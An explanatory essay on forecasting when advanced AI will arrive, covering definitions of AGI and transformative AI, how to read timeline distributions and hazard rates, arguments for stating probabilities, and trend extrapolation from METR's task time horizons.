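# Fixed timelines and unknown obstacles in forecasting AI progress

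## What is an AI timeline, and what would make one fixed?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. A forecaster may give it as a single date or as a probability distribution over possible dates. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish timelines, and their central estimates range from the next few years to the next century.

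Some forecasters measure how fast AI is improving, decide how good it has to become, and work out when it will get there. Critics reply that this calculation leaves out obstacles nobody has thought of yet. A *named obstacle* is a missing capability or resource that someone has identified in advance, such as the ability to learn on the job. An *unknown obstacle* is a problem that nobody has identified yet but that someone must solve to reach the goal. How much unknown obstacles weaken a forecast depends on what it predicts and how definite it is.

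### What the forecasts are about

The most familiar target is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The term has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight notions of AGI or something close to it in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. A stricter target, top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

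Surveys of AI researchers use two other targets. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They defined high-level machine intelligence as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation of labour as arriving when machines could do the same for every occupation. They told respondents to consider only whether each was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. An older survey by Müller and Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for a much lower bar, machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Sarma and colleagues at one point attach that older definition to the newer survey's results.

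Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, uses the term more loosely for AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that such milestones are vague and may come years apart. Ord conceded both points, but replied that forecasters who choose a precise target, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, must also forecast how that event relates to the deadline people care about.

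Transformative AI would not necessarily come after the other targets. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, points out that AI could transform the world by complementing people, without first outdoing them at every task.

Two forecasts with different targets may therefore both be right. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, usually inside the company that built it; products and workplaces take it up; and its effects show in productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 need not disagree about anything. (The gap may be shorter for software, as the same authors note: ChatGPT had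 100 million users within two months.)

A forecast date depends on the conditions it assumes as much as on how its terms are defined. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, states in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. They leave out any slowdown that a government might impose. Someone who expects such a slowdown could accept the group's dates under that assumption and still forecast later ones.

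But different definitions don't explain every gap between forecasts. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave, in aggregate, a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why automating every occupation would take another 69 years. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and suspect that much of it is an effect of the wording. They also allow for other causes, since they asked the labour group about particular jobs first, such as truck driver and surgeon, and told only the machine intelligence group to assume that science would continue undisturbed. A reader who finds two conflicting dates should therefore check the definitions first, but they may not explain the whole difference.

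### How to read a distribution

Kokotajlo's own forecast is a useful example because he is known for expecting AI soon. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which an AI company sets off a runaway process of AI improving AI. In the forecast Ord reported in March 2026, Kokotajlo gives top-expert-dominating AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, a 50% chance by 2030, and a 90% chance by some year after 2050. The forecast peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then.

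The peak is the *mode*, the single most likely year. The *median*, here 2030, is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The *80% interval* runs from 2027 to after 2050, with Kokotajlo giving a 10% chance to an earlier date and a 10% chance to a later one. The curve is lopsided because arrival cannot come earlier than today but can be late by any amount. The long stretch of late dates puts the median after the mode.

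Newspapers have confused a forecast's mode with its median. In early 2026, several reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some of these articles had compared his old mode, 2027, with a new median. His median was already 2028 when the scenario was published. It had since moved to December 2030, so his forecast did get later, but part of the reported delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

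A fourth number, the *hazard rate*, is less familiar but more useful for thinking about obstacles. It is the probability that the AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms, and his shares can be converted into hazard rates. The current term has 28% of the probability and the next has 35%. If such an AI has not arrived by January 2029, the distribution therefore implies a 35 in 72 chance, or 49%, that it arrives in the following four years. That is equivalent to a constant hazard rate of about 15% a year.

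| Period | Share of the probability | Chance of arrival, if none before | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | not calculable | at most about 6% up to 2050 |

The rate rises and then falls, even though AI will presumably be better in 2040 than in 2030, because a long wait is evidence of an obstacle. If the short routes to expert-level AI work, somebody will probably have taken one by 2033. If nobody has by 2037, an obstacle is the more likely explanation, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be overcome the following year. A forecaster can therefore use the late part of the curve to leave room for obstacles, whether or not anyone has identified them. Kokotajlo's published figures do not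 show how much of his 24% is meant to allow for them.

The same shares show why forecast dates slip. If January 2029 passes without arrival and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else, 72 percentage points remain. The next presidential term holds 35 of them, just under half, so his median would fall just after January 2033. Arithmetic alone can therefore move a forecaster's median by about two years, with no change in assumptions. It also makes a broad distribution hard to prove wrong, because no single uneventful year is strong evidence against it.

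When Ord divides the distribution by presidential terms, he calls the event transformative AI, although Kokotajlo was forecasting expert-level performance. This small slip shows how easily two targets can be confused. The distribution also reflects Kokotajlo's view at only one point in time. Within two weeks, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for expert-level performance had moved about a year and a half earlier, and the group's next update shortened its timelines slightly again.

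### Three ways of being definite

People who object to "fixed timelines" may have any of three claims in mind.

The simplest kind of timeline is a **single date**, which says that AI of a given kind will arrive in a given year. The hazard rate is zero before that year, and arrival is certain during it. Few forecasters defend this. The AI Futures Project says that it cannot confidently predict a specific year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author of the 2027 scenario, suggests reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Anthropic has come closer than most to naming a single date, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that prediction a chance of around 6%, using a definition set out in the post. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also hedged in February 2025,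 when he wrote of "possibly" 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly" no later than 2030.

A **fixed-timeline model** is more interesting. The phrase is a working label and not an established term. It stands for a model in which progress follows a set course in calendar time, so that the arrival date follows from the present level, the pace and the threshold. The AI Futures Project's update of summer 2026 contains a very clear example. Its target is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

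months to arrival = doubling time × log₂ [(threshold uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Other models in this family extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete.

An obstacle can affect such a formula only by lengthening the doubling time or raising the threshold, and an obstacle the forecaster has not thought of does neither. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs does not change this. A forecaster can try thousands of combinations of present uplift, pace and threshold and get a distribution of results, perhaps a wide one, but progress still follows the formula in every run. The width of the distribution reflects uncertainty about the values of those three quantities, but not about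 whether they are the right quantities to use. The group knows this, and its members adjust their fuller model's results before publishing personal forecasts.

An **explicit distribution that commits to no pace** makes a weaker claim. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs and averaged the curves. Nobody had to say how fast AI improves or what remains to be done. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, is also a judgement, which he offers partly because experts disagree so widely. Because nothing in the method ties the answers to a pace or to the remaining work, they can depend on how the question is asked. Respondents who named years for set probabilities put the 50% point for high-level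 machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named probabilities for set years put it 34 years away.

A curve from a fixed-timeline model can look identical to one from pure judgement, so readers have to ask how the forecaster drew a curve to know which kind it is.

### Two objections from unknown obstacles

The opposing view also has stronger and weaker versions. On the **wider-or-later view**, forecasters can still give probabilities, but they should widen their distributions or shift them later to allow for unknown obstacles. Ord argues along these lines in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), saying that when AI masters one benchmark after another, nobody can tell whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Some people who build forecasting models agree. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the forecasts from his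 group's model were overconfident. He cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". Obstacles can only delay progress, so a forecaster who also widens the distribution toward earlier dates must believe in unknown shortcuts too.

The **no-number view** goes further. If nobody can list the obstacles, nobody can count them or estimate how long they will take to overcome, so any probability for a given year lacks a basis, even if the forecaster is modest and the interval is wide. Someone who holds this view cannot consistently call AGI by 2030 unlikely, because "unlikely" is a rough probability.

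The later sections test each pairing of claim and objection, and the pairings differ a good deal in difficulty. Either objection defeats a single date, since any real chance of delay refutes it. On the wider-or-later view, a fixed-timeline model needs a correction, and the dispute is about its size; on the no-number view, nobody could know that size. The wider-or-later view may have little force against an explicit distribution, and only the no-number view rules out giving a distribution at all. A forecaster who already puts 24% on the years after 2037 can answer that this figure accounts for the obstacles, and a wider-or-later critic would have to show that 24% is too low.

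## Why should anyone put a date or a probability on AI's arrival?

Someone who refuses to give any probability for AI's arrival still has to decide what to do about it, such as whether to train safety inspectors now or in ten years. Defenders of explicit timelines start from such decisions. They add that people can check numbers afterwards, that critics can use a model to show where they disagree, and that listeners tend to hear "we cannot know" as "not soon".

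### Decisions already imply a probability

Suppose a government must choose between preparing for very capable AI now and waiting. "Early" means within the next ten years. Preparing costs 10 units whatever happens, and if AI arrives early the government loses another 20, because preparation only limits the damage. Waiting costs 5 if AI arrives late and 100 if it arrives early. (The figures are invented.)

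| Total cost | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 30 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 5 |

If p is the probability of early arrival, the expected loss is 10 + 20p from preparing and 5(1 − p) + 100p, or 5 + 95p, from waiting. Preparing therefore has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 5/75, about 7%.

Given these costs, waiting is a good policy only if the chance of early arrival is below 7%. A government that waits is therefore acting as if the chance were that low, even if its ministers sincerely believe that nobody can know and have never written down a number. Leaving the number unstated makes this judgement harder for others to examine.

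The government also only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 7%, not the date of arrival. Ord and Kokotajlo would both prepare, even though Ord's median for transformative AI is eight years later than Kokotajlo's for expert-level AI. Forethought reports that Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years, and Kokotajlo gives 28% by January 2029. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk and expects AGI much later, gives it a 3% to 10% chance over the next 10 to 15 years in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. That range includes 7%, so a more exact estimate could change his decision.

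The break-even probability depends on the costs. If preparing cost 40 instead of 10, it would waste 35 when AI came late and save 40 when it came early, and the break-even probability would rise to 35/75, or 47%. Ord and Kokotajlo might well make different choices then. A rough lower bound on the probability is enough to decide on a low-cost precaution, but the decision about an expensive one can depend on the differences that forecasters argue about.

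Sometimes a decision requires both an early and a late bound. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes an imaginary town near a volcano whose experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in ten years. The town needs an evacuation plan because a year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks.

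One objection is that people can decide well without probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, an essay that denies that maximising expected utility is the only way to decide, recommends proposing actions, criticising them in proportion to the importance of the decision, and choosing whichever survives best. Minimax regret, a formal rule that also uses no probabilities, selects the action whose worst possible mistake is smallest. In the example, preparing can turn out at most 5 worse than waiting, while waiting can turn out as much as 70 worse than preparing, so the rule favours preparing.

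The difficulty is deciding which dangers to consider. Under minimax regret, the government should also prepare for an alien invasion, provided the preparations were cheap enough. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor remark that governments must prioritise and don't worry much about aliens. Presumably they leave aliens off the list because they think an invasion improbable. Similarly, "what if AI comes early?" is a serious objection to the plan to wait only if early arrival is likely enough to matter. Choosing which dangers to consider therefore still requires a judgment of likelihood, although it may be as coarse as "well above 7%".

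### Scoring a forecast

Scott Alexander points out in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that a phrase like "very unlikely" can cover very different probabilities. His example is that people are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050 and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda Galaxy, but only the second would require entirely new physics. A percentage distinguishes the two and lets someone score the forecast afterwards.

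A common measure of forecast accuracy is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gave it 40% scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.49 and 0.16. A single event proves little, so forecasters are judged by their average score over many forecasts. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

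Squaring the error also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, but 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%, because the occasional large error adds more to her score than the frequent small gains take off.

The obvious objection to forecasting AI timelines is that nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060, which is too late to help anyone decide whom to trust in 2026. We also learn little about who forecasts better from the uneventful years in between. If one forecaster gives AI an 11% chance of arriving this year, another gives it 2%, and it doesn't arrive, their Brier scores (lower is better) are about 0.012 and 0.0004, a small difference.

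Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasting skill may not transfer from one subject to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, the record would be no reason to believe it. They also show that scores are a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. By their calculation, it would take something like a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show with 95% confidence that a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything is better than one who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. This is a strong argument against trusting a track record on human extinction, where some forecasters give far less than 1%. It matters less for AI's arrival, since most published probabilities for the coming decades are well above 1%.

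Forecasters have tried to get scores without waiting for the outcome by using *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor worry that once a tournament has published its medians, later participants will start from those and adjust only a little.

A better reply is to score forecasts of intermediate milestones, such as results on a named test by the end of next year. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well has given some evidence of being able to predict the next ones, but they question what the milestones measure. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer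 science. In their view, results on such exams are weak evidence even of whether AI will replace workers.

Milestones test part of a timeline much better than the rest. A forecaster who correctly predicts next year's test results has shown that she understands how fast AI is improving on tests. She could still be wrong about how far the tests are from AGI, because an unknown obstacle could lie between doing well on them and reaching it. Still, this partial check is better than none, and a vague forecast doesn't allow it.

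When the timing of an event is unknown, publishing a probability distribution rather than a single year also protects the forecaster's credibility if the event doesn't happen early. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) imagines a doctor who tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. If the doctor keeps giving such warnings, he will look more foolish each time, even if one of the later doses is dangerous. Had he put the risk at 5%, one harmless dose would not have proved him wrong. Ord expects people who worry about AI to look foolish in a similar way when 2027 passes, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a precise prediction.

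### Finding the disagreement

Two people can give the same date for different reasons. In the formula for the automated coder, Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20, which puts arrival about 21 months away. A critic who accepts the threshold but thinks doubling takes 9 months would get about 38 months. So would a critic who accepts the doubling time but thinks the threshold should be 200.

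The two critics would seem to agree if they gave only a date. Writing out the model shows that the first doubts its pace of progress and the second doubts its threshold. The first expects coding uplift to rise from 2 today to 3 in nine months, while the second expects it to reach about 4.5. If the measured figure is close to 3, the second critic is wrong about the pace, whatever the right threshold is.

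But the formula can't represent some disagreements. If a critic thinks AGI needs ideas nobody has had yet, a long argument about the inputs may only distract from her point.

Even then, a written argument gives her something definite to reject. For example, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that the chance of AI arriving in a given year is unusually high now. His reason was that the computing power spent on AI is growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so researchers are moving quickly through the range of resources AI might need. Benson-Tilsen replied that this inference holds if all the necessary inputs are growing, but that original thinking about intelligence is not growing nearly as fast. They now disagree about one premise, which is easier to discuss than a gap between two dates.

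Identifying where people disagree does not end the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long forecasting tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another about extinction risks. Few changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others.

### "We cannot know" and "not soon"

Ord thinks the best short answer to when transformative AI will arrive is "we don't know", but he worries that a government minister may take this as permission to assume whichever date is most convenient, as long as some expert finds it credible. In Ord's earlier version of the volcano story, a mayor hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year and carries on as if there will be none, because the experts find that outcome credible too.

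In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Alexander calls a more extreme version of this mistake the **safe uncertainty fallacy**, the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. But if you have no idea when something will happen, it could happen soon. Alexander says that people applied this fallacy to AI timelines for years, and that since 2017 AI has moved faster than most of them expected.

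Alexander's main target was an essay about AI's dangers, not its arrival date. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023), an economist at George Mason University, argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, read the essay as a call for epistemic humility. Alexander replied by imagining a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The visitors might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and a person could list dozens of harmless possibilities beside the one in which they kill everybody. A long list would not make the deadly possibility improbable, because anybody can lengthen a list by splitting its items.

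If AI could arrive in any of the next hundred years, its arrival in any single year may be unlikely, but it doesn't follow that arrival within ten years is unlikely. A lack of proof doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander is not entirely fair to Cowen, who did not simply conclude that all would be well. Cowen supported AI safety work and had funded some of it. His separate argument for going ahead was that the long period of stability was ending anyway and that a country that held back might gain nothing in return. He expected AI to overturn a great deal, probably soon, and never said it was far off.

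Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it 50%, can't work as a general method for dates either. If "AGI by 2030" and "AGI by 2040" both get 50% because we know nothing, then the chance that AGI arrives between those years is zero, which is a very confident claim for someone who knows nothing. The rule works better as a challenge to people who give low probabilities, since anyone who gives early arrival 2% is relying on some knowledge. Astral Codex Ten made the same point in 2024, that people who refuse to say 50% do so because they know quite a lot.

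Even people who distrust forecasts can easily slip from uncertainty into a prediction of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of AI extinction risk too unreliable for policy, then say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that. Uncertainty about AI is no more reason to say "not soon" than to say "soon". A stated probability, such as Ord's 1 in 5 within five years, is at least harder to mistake for either claim.

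### Do better timelines change what anyone does?

Another criticism accepts that people can give probabilities but doubts that improving them is worth the effort. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, argued this from experience in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022). He and his colleagues had correctly predicted with confidence that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this did not help them prepare much. Somebody still had to examine each system when it appeared and work out what it could do.

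His broader argument is that most useful actions are the same on any reasonable timeline. Whether AGI is ten years away or thirty, companies need better ways to assess risk, governments need competent staff, and researchers need to do basic safety work. He thought surveys and reports had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that a more exact date would add little. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development go further and believe that a plan is fragile if it has to change with every new forecast.

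If every credible estimate of the chance of early arrival lies between 15% and 60%, and preparing breaks even at 7%, further research on the probability cannot change the decision, and the money is better spent on preparing. But that conclusion still relies on a rough timeline, because it would not persuade somebody who put the chance at 1%.

It also fails for costly or slow projects. Commenters on Brundage's post pointed out that a technology that needs 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away, and that investing in chips or a favoured AI company could cost billions. Brundage agreed that large investments were more sensitive to timelines than the policy work he had in mind. He had also made an exception for extreme differences, such as one year against a hundred. That exception is broad in 2026, since Ord's 80% interval runs from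 3 years to 100.

Ord gives a more ordinary example, a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have some influence. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the project keeps about 80% of its value. On Kokotajlo's distribution, which has its median in 2030, it would keep less than half. The book might still be the author's best option in either case, because a person's best project is often several times better than their second best. People who drop a good five-year project for a mediocre one-year project because the median date is near are treating the median as a deadline. Using the whole probability can lead them to keep the slow project, which is the opposite of what many people expect.

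### Numbers without their models

Benson-Tilsen argues that published probabilities do harm even when people can use them. First, they contribute to *information cascades*, in which each person adopts a view partly because others hold it, and the next person counts that as further evidence. If nine people copy one forecaster's date, a newcomer sees ten forecasts in agreement, although only one person did any work. Second, a single number mixes what the forecaster has thought about with what he hasn't, so readers can't pick out the useful part. Benson-Tilsen's own probability for AGI depends on how many people will be doing original research in 15 years, and he says he has no idea how many that will be.

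Despite this, he reluctantly gives numbers. Besides the 3% to 10% already mentioned, he gives a 40% to 45% chance that AGI arrives over the following 45 years or so, and his median is around 2075. Without these numbers, a reader would know that he disagrees with people who expect AGI soon, but not whether he expects it ten or fifty years later than they do.

Alexander doesn't think it is a flaw that probabilities leave out the reasoning behind them. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and so does a coin you suspect is biased in an unknown direction, even though you know more about the first. The probability describes how likely each outcome is, and anyone who wants the reasoning can ask for it. This answers the objection that the number itself is misleading, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about copying, because people who repeat a date often don't ask for the reasoning. Narayanan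 and Kapoor propose that forecasters publish a clear account of their evidence and method with every forecast. A cascade of copied views could start just as easily from a phrase like "AGI is close" as from a number, and Benson-Tilsen himself says that people take their views from other people's actions and general mood.

He also describes how a shared forecast can cause trouble even if it is correct. Suppose funders agree that AGI will probably come within ten years, and each pays for the few projects at the top of the same list. Projects that would help within ten years get more money than they can use well, and a project that would help in thirty years gets none, although under the forecast there was still a real chance that it would be needed. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because they expect no funding, so funders see few good ones to support.

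## How does a model turn a trend in AI progress into an arrival date?

Many of the arrival dates that funders and ministers hear are based on a trend line on a chart. The best-known chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and shows the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A forecaster can turn this trend into an arrival date with a single formula, which combines measured numbers with guesses.

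### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR's staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and pay skilled people to do them. If people need about an hour, the task counts as a one-hour task, however long the AI takes. METR then has an AI model attempt the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of any length:

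chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, posted METR's first results for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Those two points put b at about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete a 4.5-hour task, twice its 50% horizon, 36% of the time, and would fail one in five 25-minute tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours.

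The measurements are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes, more than one and a half times the earlier estimate. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error.

But the growth is far larger than these errors. On METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 200-fold increase, or one doubling every four and a half months.

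The estimated pace depends on which years a forecaster includes. METR's original estimate, from models going back to 2019, was a doubling every 7 months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Models released since 2024 give a doubling time of 3 to 3.5 months, or at least tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the faster trend, warns that it may reflect METR's choice of coding tasks, which AI companies concentrate on. As a check, the post uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Progress on that index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, so coding alone probably doesn't explain the change.

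### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a threshold, the time horizon at which she thinks AI will have reached the target. She then counts the doublings between the present horizon and the threshold:

arrival = start + doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present horizon)

Suppose the threshold is one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon has to grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, AI reaches the threshold after 29.5 months, in mid-2028. At 7 months per doubling, it takes almost 52 months, until mid-2030.

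| Threshold | Doublings needed | 3 months each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | early 2027 | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 9.0 | spring 2028 | early 2029 | spring 2031 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | autumn 2028 | late summer 2029 | spring 2032 |

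The doubling time usually affects the date most, because it applies to every remaining doubling. Lengthening it from 4 months to 7 delays the one-work-year threshold by 22 months. Tripling the threshold adds only 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at the faster pace. A forecaster would have to raise the threshold from one work-year to about 46 to produce the same 22-month delay. An error in the present horizon matters least. If the true horizon were 20% lower, the date would move by less than six weeks.

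The threshold can still matter a lot, because forecasters disagree widely about it. Working from the same chart, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* set the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years and another set it at a month and a half. That 80-fold difference is 6.3 doublings, which separates their dates by 25 months if each doubling takes 4 months.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo changed both inputs. He cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one. If ten doublings had remained, the shorter doubling time would have brought the arrival date forward by 15 months, and the lower threshold by another 6. In his group's fuller model, which does not rest on this formula alone, his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The shorter doubling time came partly from new measurements, but he lowered the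 threshold because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is much more personal evidence.

Nobody has measured the time horizon at which a system becomes an automated coder, because nobody has seen such a system. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to one. If a system can do year-long tasks of the kind METR sets but still can't replace a company's engineers, setting the threshold at a longer time horizon won't fix the forecast.

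### When each doubling is faster than the last

A constant doubling time is also an assumption. Some forecasters expect doublings to get quicker, partly because going from one-month projects to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day projects to two-day projects. They also argue that an AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any steady exponential.

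Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The next doublings take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. With T as the first doubling time and r as the ratio between successive ones, n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

For 7.4 doublings, this gives about 22 months, which brings the one-year threshold forward from mid-2028 to late 2027. As n grows, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months, so the trend reaches every threshold, however high, before the end of summer 2029. Reaching a threshold of a million work-years, for example, takes 38 months.

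On this curve, the date depends mostly on the 10% reduction in time from each doubling to the next, and hardly at all on the threshold. If each doubling took only 5% less time than the last, the limit would be 80 months instead of 40. A forecaster would need a long and precise series of measurements to tell those two rates apart, and METR's series is short and noisy.

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* gave about 40% of the weight to a curve of this kind. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, which puts the limit at 45 months. In 2025 a computational physicist who had read the code pointed out that this limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Another reader reran the simulation from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.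 The physicist also objected that the simulations varied other inputs but held the 10% reduction per doubling fixed, although it was one of the most influential inputs.

The same critic doubted the argument about skill. An amateur can often get through a one-week job by following tutorials, but a one-year job may need someone with years of experience. The long job might be harder still for AI systems that learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks.

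Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, checked the critique for factual errors and accepted part of it. He agreed to drop one argument for the accelerating curve, and his revised model treated the rate of acceleration as uncertain. He still disagreed about method, and the physicist thought most of the objections still applied after the revision. The curve only has to be roughly right for a few years, since the model switches to another method once the horizon reaches the threshold. Even so, the run with nanoseconds shows that the curve could produce early dates from almost any starting point, so the early dates depended little on how capable AI was in 2025.

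AI progress has stayed closer to the accelerating curve than some readers expected. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, one reply noted that the curve predicted 4 hours by the end of 2025 and doubted that any model would reach that level that year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours in early 2026, only months behind the curve. Quick doublings may mean that growth is accelerating, or only that it has moved to a faster but steady pace.

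### Adding AI's own contribution to research

If AI helps to build better AI, growth may accelerate, and modellers can represent this directly. The AI Futures Project's current model uses a loop. AI systems and human engineers together produce coding work. The amount of that work, along with computing power for experiments and skill in choosing which experiments to run (*research taste*), determines how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms and more hardware raise *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. More effective compute leads to more capable AI, which does more of the coding and research.

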